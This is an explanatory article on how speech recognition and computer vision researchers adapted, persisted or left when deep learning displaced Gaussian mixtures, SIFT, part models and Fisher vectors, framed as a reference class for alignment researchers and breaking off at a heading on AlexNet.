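# How researchers fared when deep learning replaced handcrafted methods in speech, vision and language

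## Handcrafted features, neural networks and the parts of a researcher's expertise

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, which learn from data what to measure in it. Between about 2009 and 2017 it replaced methods that specialists in speech recognition, computer vision and machine translation had spent careers refining. Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next word piece from very large amounts of text. From 2018 they took over many of the separate tasks of natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language.

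Of the researchers who had mastered the older methods, some retrained, some left, some went on publishing much as before, and a few had been working on neural networks all along. What happened to them bears on AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what their designers intend. Much alignment work now addresses large language models, and another change of method could make part of it obsolete. The earlier cases could serve as what forecasters call a reference class, a set of past cases used to predict a new one, but the comparison needs care. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 machine learning scientists through the change to deep learning and warn that it was atypical, because industry accelerated it and it moved unusually fast through a field with short conference cycles.

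### The older pipeline

For decades, a typical recognition system had two parts, which *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) calls the feature extractor and the classifier. The extractor turned raw data, such as the pixels of an image, into a short list of numbers. The classifier used those numbers to assign the input to a category, often by computing a weighted sum and comparing it with a threshold. Usually only the classifier learned from examples. People designed the extractor largely by hand and built most of what they knew about the task into it.

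LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) use the Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf, to explain why researchers did not simply give the classifier raw pixels. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may have a great deal in common. A classifier that takes a weighted sum of pixels will tend to group the Samoyed with the wolf, so someone had to design measurements that distinguished the animals regardless of pose.

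This work is called feature engineering. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent, describes it as an important but labour-intensive way of using human ingenuity to make up for what learning algorithms could not do. Accuracy depended largely on the designer's ability to think of good features, and the task began again with each new problem. LeCun and colleagues remarked in 1998 that a large part of the pattern recognition literature described and compared feature sets. A researcher could build a whole reputation on designing features, a task that learning algorithms would later take over.

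### One filter, written by hand and then learned

A very small case shows what changed. The online textbook page Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* starts from an image of six identical rows, with 1 for a white pixel and 0 for a black one:

1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1

A programmer who wants to find edges can write a filter with two weights, (1, −1), and slide it along the row. At each position the filter multiplies the left pixel by 1 and the right pixel by −1 and adds the results. The output is

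0 1 0 0 0 −1 0

with a 1 where white turns to black, a −1 where black turns to white, and 0 everywhere else. If the programmer turns the image on its side, the output is all zeros, because the filter compares only horizontal neighbours. Horizontal edges need another filter, and someone has to think of it.

Now suppose that nobody knows the weights. Call them *a* and *b*, and give a learning program only the image and the desired output. For each row, the squared difference between the filter's output and the desired one is

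2(*a* + *b*)² + (*a* − 1)² + (*b* + 1)²

The first term comes from the two places where both pixels are white and the right answer is 0, and the other two terms come from the two edges. Gradient descent calculates how this error would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. If both weights start at zero and the step size is the textbook's 0.03, the first step over all six rows takes them to 0.36 and −0.36, the second to 0.59 and −0.59, and the tenth to about 0.99 and −0.99. The textbook starts from random weights; one of its runs also ended near 0.99 and −0.99, and another at 1.04 and −0.93. The program has learned approximately the edge detector, although nobody programmed in the rule that an edge is a difference between neighbours.

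The example makes learning look easier than it usually is, because the desired output came from the handwritten filter, so the program recovered an answer that somebody already had. In a real image classifier, the label is only a word such as "dog", and no one supplies the correct output for any filter inside the network.

Backpropagation deals with this. Each unit in a network takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and passes it through a simple non-linear function. Once the network has produced its answer, the algorithm computes how the error *E* depends on the final outputs and then works backwards with the chain rule of calculus. Write *z*ₖ for the weighted sum that enters unit *k*, *y*ⱼ for the output of unit *j* in the layer below, and *w*ⱼₖ for the weight between them. Then

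∂*E*/∂*w*ⱼₖ = *y*ⱼ × ∂*E*/∂*z*ₖ

gives the correction for that weight, and

∂*E*/∂*y*ⱼ = Σₖ *w*ⱼₖ × ∂*E*/∂*z*ₖ

carries the calculation down to the next layer. Repeated as far as the input, this gives every weight its own gradient, so that the word "dog" at the top can adjust an edge filter at the bottom. In image networks, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton write, the first layer typically comes to detect edges, the second finds arrangements of edges, and the third may assemble these into parts of familiar objects. For large filters in stacked layers, Dive into Deep Learning notes, it might be impossible for a person to specify what each one should do.

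Neural networks still relied on some human knowledge. LeCun and colleagues argued in 1998 that no learning technique succeeds without some prior knowledge of the task, and they put that knowledge into the architecture, the pattern of connections in the network. The sliding filter, for example, uses the same two weights at every position, which builds in the assumption that an edge looks the same wherever it appears.

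### Why the change came when it did

Researchers had argued for relying less on hand design long before 2012. In 1998, "Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" gave cheap fast machines, large databases and better learning methods as reasons to do so, and a bank-check reader built on its ideas was in commercial use. Yet LeCun, Bengio and Hinton recall that in those same years most machine learning researchers abandoned neural networks, and the vision and speech communities ignored them. Many expected gradient descent to get stuck in poor local minima, settings of the weights that no small change can improve, but this rarely turned out to be a problem in large networks.

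That account comes from three people whose side won. Hsu (2025), a historian at the Computer History Museum, is kinder to the doubters in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. Hsu writes that neural networks could not consistently beat other learning algorithms until there was enough data and computing power. Given the results available in 2000, it was reasonable for a specialist to choose another method.

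The change was mostly in the quantity of data and computing power. In 2009, Fei-Fei Li's group at Stanford completed ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs several orders of magnitude larger than earlier image datasets. Graphics processors, chips made for 3D games, were good at the repeated matrix multiplications that training requires. Nvidia had made them easier to program in 2007, and they let researchers train networks 10 to 20 times faster. Training methods also improved. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, credit pre-training (learning layers of features from unlabelled data first), a simpler non-linear function that made deep networks easier to train, and dropout, a technique against memorising the training examples. They add that free software later made complicated networks easy to build and reuse. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet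 Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network of 60 million weights on 1.3 million labelled images.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Two graduate students using graphics processors slightly beat the best result on TIMIT, a small speech benchmark. Li's group completes ImageNet. |
| 2010 | Essentially the same network beats the best systems at large-vocabulary speech recognition. The annual ImageNet contest begins. |
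| 2012 | Google puts a neural speech recogniser into Android voice search. The Toronto network AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest. |
| 2013 | LeCun, Bengio and others found ICLR, a conference for deep learning. |
| 2016 | Google begins moving its translation service to neural networks. |
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, the network design behind later language models. |
| 2018 | Google releases BERT, a transformer pre-trained on text that researchers then adapt to many language tasks. |
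| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November. |
| 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 in March. |
| 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton shares the Nobel Prize in Physics. |
| 2025 | The Computer History Museum publishes AlexNet's source code. |
| 2026 | Bao and colleagues issue the October version of their career study. |

### Five layers of expertise

What did a specialist lose when a network learned better features than the specialist could design? That depends on which part of the specialist's knowledge one has in mind. A rough division into five layers helps:

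1. Knowledge of the problem and its data: how speakers slur their words, say, or which photographs people label wrongly.
2. Evaluation: building a fair test, and telling a real improvement from luck.
3. General mathematics and statistics, such as probability, optimisation and linear algebra.
4. Systems engineering: making large programs run fast on the hardware to hand.
5. Mastery of one particular method, with its settings, its tricks and its usual ways of failing.

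There are reasons to expect these layers to lose value at different rates, though the record of each field could still contradict them.

Mastery of a method seems to be the part of a researcher's expertise most likely to lose value, because it is worth something only while other people keep using and rewarding that method. Such knowledge usually becomes outdated slowly, but Bao and colleagues argue that in a shift of this kind its value can fall abruptly, as the field starts to reward the new approach instead. Replacing that knowledge is also hard, and the researcher's output drops at first.

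Skill in evaluation should last longer, since a test can score any system, however it works. The ImageNet contest measured the older methods for two years, with only marginal gains by the end, and then measured the neural network that overtook them. Individual benchmarks do become obsolete, however. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing. One recalled that the field spent about 20 years improving at part-of-speech tagging (marking words as nouns, verbs and so on). Interviewees contrasted this with modern benchmarks, which models "solve" within a few years or even months. Skill in designing tests may therefore last longer than a reputation built on a single test.

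The mathematics carried over almost unchanged, since backpropagation is an application of the chain rule. But mathematical training could also give researchers reasons to avoid deep networks, such as the worry about local minima. Bao and colleagues note that many machine learning researchers also thought deep networks lacked theoretical elegance.

Skill in systems engineering may even become more valuable after a change of method, if the new method needs more computation. Alex Krizhevsky's contribution in 2012 owed much to what Hsu calls a keen ability to wring performance out of graphics processors. However, the particular tools date quickly. *Deep Learning for AI* describes earlier, "heroic" efforts to run neural speech recognisers on signal-processing chips and on transputers, a type of parallel processor now largely forgotten. Shared software also reduces the advantage of engineering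 skill. Some of the researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed remembered writing their code from scratch or using programs that only their own group had.

Knowledge of the problem is the hardest part of a researcher's expertise to classify. Researchers had built much of it into the feature extractor of the older pipeline, and knowledge that existed only in that form was lost when neural networks replaced the extractor. Researchers could still use the same understanding if they could apply it to designing networks, choosing training data or diagnosing errors. Even speech scientists themselves may not have known how much of their knowledge was about speech, and how much was about one way of encoding it, until that encoding became obsolete.

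### Adapting, persisting and leaving

Established researchers, those who had published in the field before the new method took over, could respond by adaptation, persistence or exit. Adaptation means changing topic or method toward the new approach. Persistence is the opposite, and means how similar a researcher's new papers are to their earlier ones. Exit means no longer publishing in the venues that a study tracks.

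Bao and colleagues measure persistence by the similarity between a scientist's new and earlier papers at ICML and NeurIPS, the two leading machine learning conferences that predate the shift to deep learning. For each year, they have a language model compare the titles and abstracts of the new papers with those of an equally large sample of the earlier ones. The similarity score runs from 0 to 100, and a low score counts as adaptation. A scientist who applies deep learning to an old problem therefore counts as having adapted. So does one who leaves the old method for something other than deep learning, because the score measures how much a person's work has changed, not whether it has moved toward deep learning.

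Persistence in this sense also doesn't show that a researcher backed the wrong method. *Deep Learning for AI* describes AlexNet as basically the kind of network that Yann LeCun and collaborators had been developing for many years. Hinton stayed with neural networks through the decades when most of the field had given up on them, and the University of Toronto's *Neural network behind Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize to be preserved* traces AlexNet to that research.

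Exit needs the most caution of the three. A researcher who joined a company and stopped publishing counts as an exit from ICML and NeurIPS. So does one who sent every later paper to ICLR, the new deep learning conference, perhaps because they had adapted so well to deep learning. A count of exits alone cannot distinguish these researchers from those whose skills were no longer in demand.

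## Speech recognition: from Gaussian mixtures to neural acoustic models

Speech recognition was the first large success of deep learning, and it changed in two stages roughly a decade apart. Around 2010, researchers replaced one component of the standard recogniser with a deep network and kept nearly everything else. End-to-end systems, single networks that map sound directly to text, later replaced the rest. Speech researchers therefore had several years to learn about neural networks while much of what they already knew was still in use.

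The standard recogniser was the GMM-HMM system, which combined Gaussian mixture models with a hidden Markov model. Almost all large-vocabulary recognisers relied on hidden Markov models when Gales and Young surveyed the field in *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (2008).

### How a GMM-HMM system turned sound into words

The system first cut the recording into short slices, about 100 a second, and reduced each to a few dozen numbers. It measured the energy in a set of frequency bands, took logarithms and applied a cosine transform. Researchers call the results cepstral coefficients, and usually added figures for how fast each was changing. The cosine transform made the coefficients roughly independent of one another, which the mixture models needed.

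The hidden Markov model represents a word as a chain of speech sounds, or phones, and each phone as a short chain of states, often three. It assumes that the statistics of the sound stay constant within a state and change abruptly between states. Bourlard and Morgan, in *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition*, call this assumption clearly wrong for natural speech, but it permits some powerful statistical methods.

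For every slice *x* and every state *s*, a Gaussian mixture model supplied a score:

*p*(*x* | *s*) = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ *N*(*x*; *μ*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ)

Each *N* is a bell-shaped distribution centred on *μ*ᵢ, one typical sound for that state, with spread *v*ᵢ and weight *c*ᵢ. A state needs several because people pronounce the same sound differently. Columbia University's lecture slides *Deep Learning for Computer Vision, Speech, and Language* trace the mixtures to Bell Labs, where researchers wanted voice dialling that worked for any caller.

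A phone also sounds different depending on its neighbours, so specialists modelled triphones, phones with a particular sound on each side. There are tens of thousands of these, and some never appear in the training recordings. Specialists therefore used a decision tree to sort triphones by questions about their neighbours (is the next sound a nasal?) and pooled the states of those that sounded alike, which left a few thousand "tied" states. The baseline in Microsoft's 2011 experiments on telephone conversations had 9,304 tied states, each with 40 Gaussians over 39 measurements. Each Gaussian had a weight, plus a mean and a variance for every measurement, so there were 9,304 × 40 × 79, or 29.4 million, numbers to estimate.

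The decoder searched for the word sequence *W* that maximised *p*(*X* | *W*) × *P*(*W*), where *X* is the whole recording. The mixtures and the Markov chain supplied *p*(*X* | *W*), and a language model supplied *P*(*W*), usually by predicting each word from the one or two before it. There are too many possible sentences to try them all, so the decoder used the Viterbi algorithm, which works through the recording slice by slice. For each state, it compares the paths that could lead there, keeps only the best, adds the logarithm of the new mixture score and stores a pointer to the previous state. At the end, it follows the pointers back from the best final state to recover the words.

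Young (2001), in *Statistical Modelling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)*, considered the technology mature enough for a variety of real applications. By then, much of the craft lay in refinements. Bell (2025), in *Neural Networks for Acoustic Modelling*, a lecture for Edinburgh students, lists those in Cambridge University's 2000 system, which contained no neural networks. They included gender-dependent models, corrections for the speaker's vocal tract length, six passes over the recording and the combination of several systems. The system's word error rate on a standard test of telephone speech was 19.3%. (The rate is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number actually spoken, so it can exceed 100%.)

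### The neural recognisers of the 1990s

Speech researchers had tried neural networks before and mostly given them up. In 1988 Hervé Bourlard visited Nelson Morgan's institute in Berkeley, and the two began work on a hybrid system that used a network for scoring and a hidden Markov model for everything else.

The two parts do not fit together directly. A network that learns to classify slices estimates *P*(*s* | *x*), the probability of the state given the sound, while the Markov model needs the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' rule connects them:

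*P*(*s* | *x*) / *P*(*s*) = *p*(*x* | *s*) / *p*(*x*)

Since *p*(*x*) is the same for every state, it does not affect which path scores highest, and dividing each network output by *P*(*s*), the state's share of the training slices, is enough. Suppose silence fills 30% of those slices and the opening of a "b" only 0.1%, and for a new slice the network gives silence a probability of 0.6 and the "b" 0.02. Dividing gives 2 for silence and 20 for the "b", so the sound is ten times as likely given the "b" as given silence. The network gave silence the higher probability only because silence is so common in the training slices.

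The idea was sound, but its results fell behind those of Gaussian systems. *(Deep) Neural Networks*, an older set of slides from the University of Edinburgh, describes a typical network of the time with 4,000 hidden units and 54 outputs, one for each phone regardless of its neighbours. The network roughly matched GMM-HMM systems on *Wall Street Journal* text but made more errors on broadcast news and telephone conversations. By 1998 the gap on broadcast news was wide. Bell gives a word error rate of 20.8% for a hybrid that combined several networks, against 13.5% for the best Gaussian system.

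Morgan explained the reasons in a 2013 talk, which SuperLectures recorded. A network with thousands of outputs, one for each phone in context, had not seemed a good idea with the data and computers of the time, so Morgan's group factored the problem into smaller networks. This did not work at all for the first six months or more, until colleagues at the research institute SRI developed good smoothing methods. Almost everyone else was working on Gaussian mixtures. Their means and variances can be adjusted in simple ways, so refinements accumulated, and the few remaining neural groups could hardly keep up.

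On those error rates, most groups were right to choose Gaussian mixtures. But Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that years of tuning had brought the leading systems to a local minimum, so almost any sufficiently new method would raise the error rate at first. One of Bourlard's examples had raised it to 130%. He worried that a whole field could get stuck if it pursued only what lowered the error rate, because it would suppress innovation. The argument is hard to act on, though, because bad ideas raise the error rate too.

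A competition to find better features for speech recognition on mobile phones required entrants to use a GMM-HMM recogniser, so Morgan's colleagues used their network's outputs as features for the Gaussians to model. Morgan saw a social advantage in this "tandem" method, because the group no longer had to persuade anyone that hybrids were the right approach and could offer other laboratories good features to try.

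Others left academic research. At Cambridge, Tony Robinson, Mike Hochberg and Steve Renals had built a neural hybrid called ABBOT. According to a University of Sheffield project page, Renals moved to Sheffield and continued the work, Hochberg was by then at the speech company Nuance, and Robinson had left to work full-time at SoftSound, which used parts of ABBOT. Robinson had pioneered the use of recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier output back in, to score speech sounds. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) write in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that these networks fell out of favour because they were hard to train. Robinson also started a business distributing music over dial-up internet, and later founded the speech company Speechmatics. *Speech to text in production* (2026), a Speechmatics article on Robinson's views, draws the moral that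 "being early is often indistinguishable from being wrong" from his career.

### A deep network inside the old recogniser

Li Deng of Microsoft Research had also turned away from neural networks. In the 1990s Deng had analysed why they modelled the time structure of speech poorly and then spent years on generative models, which describe how a moving vocal tract produces sound. In 2009 Deng's group and Geoffrey Hinton's in Toronto began to compare the two approaches.

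Deng and colleagues recall that the first Toronto network only narrowly beat a generative model of Deng's on the TIMIT benchmark. Researchers at Microsoft then examined the errors of both systems. The network did worse on short vowels, because its long input window blurred them, but much better on most other sounds. Its calculations were also more regular and its decoding easier, which mattered because Microsoft wanted a product.

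For large vocabularies, the Microsoft researchers gave the network one output for every tied triphone state, which Morgan's group had thought impractical. They did this partly to preserve the industry's huge investment in decoder software, since a network that scored the same states as the mixtures could work with the existing decoder. Early experiments showed a large gain in accuracy. Building such a system required knowledge of both deep networks and large-scale decoders, because its developers had to construct thousands of context-dependent units and keep the search through them fast.

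In the method Bell describes, researchers first train a complete GMM-HMM system, including its decision tree. They run it over recordings with known transcripts to work out which tied state each slice of audio belongs to, a procedure called forced alignment. They then train the network to predict that state from the slice and its neighbours. Finally, they drop the mixtures, divide the network's outputs by the state frequencies and decode as before.

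The network thus learned from labels that the old system had produced. In Microsoft's experiments on Bing voice search, a more accurate aligning system led to a more accurate hybrid. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint article by groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, reports this result. Brian Kingsbury, one of the IBM authors, had earlier worked with Morgan on a neural hybrid. *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, by Morgan, Ellis and colleagues, describes that hybrid, and its title echoes Bourlard's. The joint article compares hybrid and GMM-HMM systems on five large-vocabulary tasks. The figures are word error rates in per cent, except for Bing, where they are sentence error rates.

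| Task | Hours of training data | Hybrid | GMM-HMM, same data | GMM-HMM, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard telephone speech, test set 1 | 309 | 18.5 | 27.4 | 18.6 (2,000 hours) |
| Switchboard telephone speech, test set 2 | 309 | 16.1 | 23.6 | 17.1 (2,000 hours) |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 17.5 | 18.8 | – |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 30.4 | 36.2 | – |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 12.3 | – | 16.0 (far more than 5,870 hours) |
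| YouTube | 1,400 | 47.6 | 52.3 | – |

The hybrid had the lower error rate in every comparison, even where the older system had several times as much data, but the size of the gap depended on the baseline. The hybrid made about a third fewer errors than the Switchboard baseline, which made a single pass and did not adapt to individual speakers. On the second Switchboard test set, Cambridge's heavily engineered system from 2000 had already reached an error rate of 19.3%, and the GMM-HMM system with 2,000 hours of data, which adapted to speakers and made several passes, reached 17.1%. The hybrid's error rate was one percentage point lower than that, with less than a sixth of the data. Where both systems had the same data, the smallest relative gains were 7% on broadcast news and 9% on YouTube, the two tasks where the baseline adapted to speakers. The network may have been learning some of what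 specialists had engineered by hand, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Hinton and colleagues report that feature-engineering techniques such as vocal tract correction helped deep networks less than shallow ones. Deng and colleagues found that adapting a deep network to each speaker helped surprisingly little. Deep networks can handle correlated inputs, so they did not need the cosine transform and did significantly better without it, on the plain energies of the frequency bands. Specialists in noisy speech could transfer their methods for cleaning up features fairly directly, but often not their methods for adjusting the Gaussians.

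For a while, Gaussian mixtures could still improve a neural system's results. Combining Google's hybrid with the old GMM-HMM system lowered the voice-input error rate to 11.8%, from 12.2% for the best network alone.

Morgan had the best claim to have been right all along, but was wary of the new systems in 2013. Morgan said they were still multilayer perceptrons, the same kind of network used in the 1990s but with more layers. When the group held the number of weights fixed on a small digit-recognition task, two hidden layers did best at the noise levels where the recogniser was usable. The choice of features still mattered, and recognisers still failed in conditions absent from their training data. Morgan expected that if people came to believe otherwise, they would be disappointed, and funding for the whole field would then fall. Deng adopted deep networks but kept arguing for combining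 them with generative models of speech, which could build in knowledge of how people talk.

### Daniel Povey and the training of whole sequences

Few researchers had more invested in Gaussian mixtures than Daniel Povey, whose Cambridge doctoral thesis of 2003 was on training them discriminatively. Ordinary training fits each state's mixture to the sounds of that state. Discriminative training looks at the whole utterance and tries to make the correct transcript, *W*\*, beat its rivals. One version, maximum mutual information (MMI), maximises

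log [ *p*(*X* | *W*\*) *P*(*W*\*) / Σ_W *p*(*X* | *W*) *P*(*W*) ]

The sum is defined over every possible transcript, which is too many to compute, so in practice a decoder first produces a lattice, a compact graph of the plausible competing transcripts, and the sum covers only those. Povey's own variant, minimum phone error, instead maximises the expected number of correct phones, an idea similar to minimum Bayes risk decoding. Povey's talk *Lattice-Based Discriminative Training*, given while he was at IBM, covered the details that took skill, such as the depth and quality of lattices, the scaling of probabilities and the smoothing of estimates.

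The formula does not require Gaussians, however, because any model that scores states, including a neural network, can supply *p*(*X* | *W*). When researchers applied MMI to deep networks on TIMIT, it improved on slice-by-slice training by about 5%.

Povey's software survived the change in much the same way. According to the project's own history, Kaldi, an open-source speech toolkit, began at a 2009 workshop focused on an improved kind of Gaussian mixture. Povey and others released it in May 2011, and he maintained it at Microsoft Research and then, from 2012, at Johns Hopkins University. Karel Veselý wrote a framework for training neural networks in it, and Kaldi became a standard way to build hybrids.

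Academic Influence's *Daniel Povey* lists the papers that followed: discriminative training of deep networks in 2013, a network design for long stretches of speech in 2015 and lattice-free MMI in 2016. Lattice-free MMI computes the sum over rival transcriptions directly, using a simpler model of phone sequences, so the network can train on whole sequences from the start. Slides from Brno University of Technology (2019) still showed a Kaldi recogniser as a network feeding a hidden Markov decoder, and listed researchers, start-ups and some big companies among Kaldi's users.

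### When end-to-end systems removed the Markov model

End-to-end systems do not use a pronunciation dictionary, a decision tree or a chain of states, so they do not need a GMM-HMM system to label the training data. Training them is difficult because a transcript gives the letters in order but not when each occurs in the audio.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2006, gets round this by considering every possible timing. For each slice of audio the network outputs a letter or a blank, then a fixed rule merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. With three slices and "–" for a blank, five outputs reduce to "no": nno, noo, no–, n–o and –no. Training adds up the probabilities of all five and adjusts the network to raise the total. Specialists in hidden Markov models would recognise the calculation, because they had long used the same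 dynamic programming to sum over paths through their models. By 2015 Google had used CTC to improve its large recurrent recognisers.

In CTC, the choice for each slice of audio doesn't depend on the letters already chosen. Transducers add a second network that takes those letters as input, and they can still process speech as it arrives, which makes them suitable for live captions. Attention models usually encode the whole recording first, then produce the transcript piece by piece, giving more weight at each step to the most relevant parts of the recording. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, is an attention model trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the web, more than a hundred times as much as Google's network had in the 2012 comparison. Yet Whisper keeps part of the old front end, since its input is still the energies in frequency bands spaced to resemble human hearing.

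Povey changed direction again. *Dan Povey's homepage* lists several papers from 2021 on decoders of the older kind, and one from 2022 on training transducers faster and with less memory. By then Povey was chief speech scientist at the electronics company Xiaomi. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 2025 publications by Povey on a better way to train CTC models, on learning representations from unlabelled speech, and on a transducer that recognises and translates speech at the same time. The persistence score that Bao and colleagues use would probably count much of this as change, although Povey has worked on whole-sequence training throughout.

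### What is left to work on

Robinson now thinks of speech recognition as closer to software than to machine learning, because developers can plug it in and it works for many purposes. According to Speechmatics, the hard problems are peripheral to recognition itself. One is turn detection, deciding when a speaker has finished, which Robinson has worked on since 1989. A pause may mean that the speaker has finished or is still thinking, and an "umm" half a second later can force the system to discard a reply it has begun to prepare. Another is diarization, working out who said what in a meeting, where a single mistake can reverse the meaning. Robinson sees the obstacle for languages with few speakers or little funding as economic, because improvements to a shared model reach every language.

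Specialists also disagree about whether voice assistants should go directly from speech to speech, without any text. Robinson prefers to keep the text because engineers can then inspect, debug and train each component separately, much as they could with a hybrid recogniser. Robinson has a commercial interest in the answer, since Speechmatics sells one of those components. Even so, Robinson concedes that speech-to-speech models will win eventually.

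### Did the hybrid years make it easier to adapt?

Being able to replace one skill at a time probably helped speech researchers adapt to neural networks. In 2011, someone who understood decoders, decision trees or forced alignment could contribute to a neural recogniser immediately and learn to train networks from colleagues. Skills that depended on Gaussian mixtures lost their value first. Companies could adopt neural networks without rebuilding their decoders, which also kept the people who understood those decoders employed.

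However, hybrids with the same division of labour between network and Markov model had existed since about 1990, and most of the field ignored them until deep networks made far fewer errors. The convenient interface made switching easier but was not enough to persuade researchers on its own.

The effect of the hybrids is also hard to separate from that of demand. Companies were putting neural recognisers into phones just as the method changed, and would have wanted people who knew about speech anyway. Deng, Povey, Morgan, Robinson and Kingsbury all stayed prominent enough to leave a record, but none of them is a Gaussian-mixture specialist who gave up speech after 2012. Such people could say whether the hybrid years helped researchers with less to offer.

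The continued usefulness of lattices and decoders may also have had a drawback, since it gave the people who were best at them less reason to start again with end-to-end models. Povey was still publishing on decoders in 2021, about six years after CTC had improved Google's recognisers.

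## Computer vision after the 2012 ImageNet result

Vision researchers had less time to adjust than speech researchers. In a 2018 interview, quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton recalled that many of the best people in speech had switched to neural networks before 2012, while the vision community "almost overnight, got turned on its head". Only one entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest was a deep network, and it won by about ten percentage points. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019).

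Researchers had spent more than a decade refining the losing methods. Some parts of those methods stayed in use after 2012, while others lost their value within months.

### SIFT, HOG and deformable part models

Researchers usually described a small piece of an image using SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which David Lowe of the University of British Columbia developed between 1999 and 2004. Like the edge filter described earlier, SIFT starts from differences between neighbouring pixels. For each pixel in a square patch, the program calculates the direction in which brightness changes fastest and the size of that change. It divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid and, within each cell, adds up the changes in each of eight directions. This gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers, which the program scales to a fixed overall length.

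Each step discards something that should not affect recognition. Brightening the whole patch leaves the differences between pixels unchanged. Doubling the contrast doubles all 128 numbers, and the scaling undoes it. An edge that shifts by a pixel or two usually stays in the same cell. Larger cells would tolerate larger shifts but blur the shape, so the grid is a compromise. (It was a good enough one that SIFT is still in use for 3D reconstruction.)

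Histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced in 2005, apply a similar idea to whole objects. A detection program divides a window into cells, measures the edge directions in each, and uses a template of learned weights to combine the measurements into a score. A template for a pedestrian might give high weights to vertical edges where the sides of the body should be. The program slides the template across the image at many sizes and reports the places with high scores.

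One rigid template copes badly with a horse that lowers its head. In 2010 Pedro Felzenszwalb, Ross Girshick and two colleagues published a detector that became standard, the deformable part model. It has a coarse "root" template for the whole object and typically eight finer templates for parts, which can move at a price. The score at position *s* is

*R*(*s*) + Σₚ max_δ [ *F*ₚ(*s* + *v*ₚ + *δ*) − *d*ₚ(*δ*) ]

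where *R* is the root template's score, *F*ₚ the score of part *p*, *v*ₚ the part's usual place relative to the root, *δ* its displacement from there, and *d*ₚ a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. Suppose a wheel template scores 3 in the expected place, 6 one cell to the right and 8 two cells to the right, and the penalty is simply the square of the displacement. The totals are 3, 5 and 4, so the model puts the wheel one cell to the right.

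Training the detector also took skill. People had drawn boxes around the objects in the training images but had not marked the parts. The training program therefore alternated between finding the best places for the parts with the current templates and refitting the templates as if those places were correct. It also ran the detector on images without the object and added the false alarms to the training set, a technique called hard negative mining.

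The standard test was PASCAL VOC, a set of cluttered photographs with 20 classes of object. Detectors were scored out of 100 on mean average precision, which is higher when a detector gives correct boxes more confidence than false alarms. Girshick, Iandola and colleagues found in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) that the part model scored 33.7 on the 2007 photographs, and 25.2 without its parts.

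Some features were far more specific. For a 2012 task that involved telling dog breeds apart, a team from Jena wrote a head detector that looked for circles, which might be eyes or noses, and kept any three that formed a triangle. The team reported on ImageNet's results page that the detector failed on dark fur, in bad light and when the head was out of the picture.

### Fisher vectors

To classify a whole photograph, a program had to turn thousands of SIFT descriptors into one list of numbers. An earlier method, the bag of visual words, sorted the descriptors into clusters and counted how many fell into each. In 2007, Florent Perronnin and Christopher Dance of Xerox proposed Fisher vectors, which also record how the descriptors in a cluster differ from its centre.

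The clusters are the components of a Gaussian mixture model, the same tool that speech researchers used to score sounds. For *N* descriptors *x*ᵢ, and a component *k* with mean *μ*ₖ, spread *σ*ₖ and weight *w*ₖ, the program computes

*u*ₖ = (1 / *N*√*w*ₖ) Σᵢ *q*ᵢₖ (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ₖ) / *σ*ₖ

*v*ₖ = (1 / *N*√(2*w*ₖ)) Σᵢ *q*ᵢₖ [ (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ₖ)² / *σ*ₖ² − 1 ]

where *q*ᵢₖ is the probability that descriptor *i* belongs to component *k*. It does this separately for every measurement in the descriptor. Apart from scaling, *u* and *v* are gradients: they give the direction in which the component's mean and spread would have to move to fit this particular image better.

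For a single component with mean 10 and spread 2, an image with two patches that both measure 12 has *u* = 1 and *v* = 0. An image whose two patches measure 8 and 16 also has *u* = 1, but its *v* is about 2.8. A bag of visual words would record a count of two for both images, so it could not distinguish them.

In *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014), an Oxford group took SIFT descriptors every three pixels at seven sizes and reduced each from 128 numbers to 80. With 256 Gaussians, this gave a list of 2 × 256 × 80 = 40,960 numbers for each image. Repeating the calculation for eight regions of the image, a common refinement, lengthened the list to 327,680. A linear support vector machine then learned each category by looking for the weighted sum of these numbers that separated images in the category from the rest by the widest margin.

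Progress came from many small choices. Normalising the block of numbers for each Gaussian separately raised mean average precision by about one point, and doubling the number of Gaussians raised it by about another. On the VOC 2007 classification task, Chatfield and colleagues reported scores of 54.5 for the bag of visual words as of 2008 and 61.7 for Fisher vectors as of 2010.

### AlexNet and the 2012 contest

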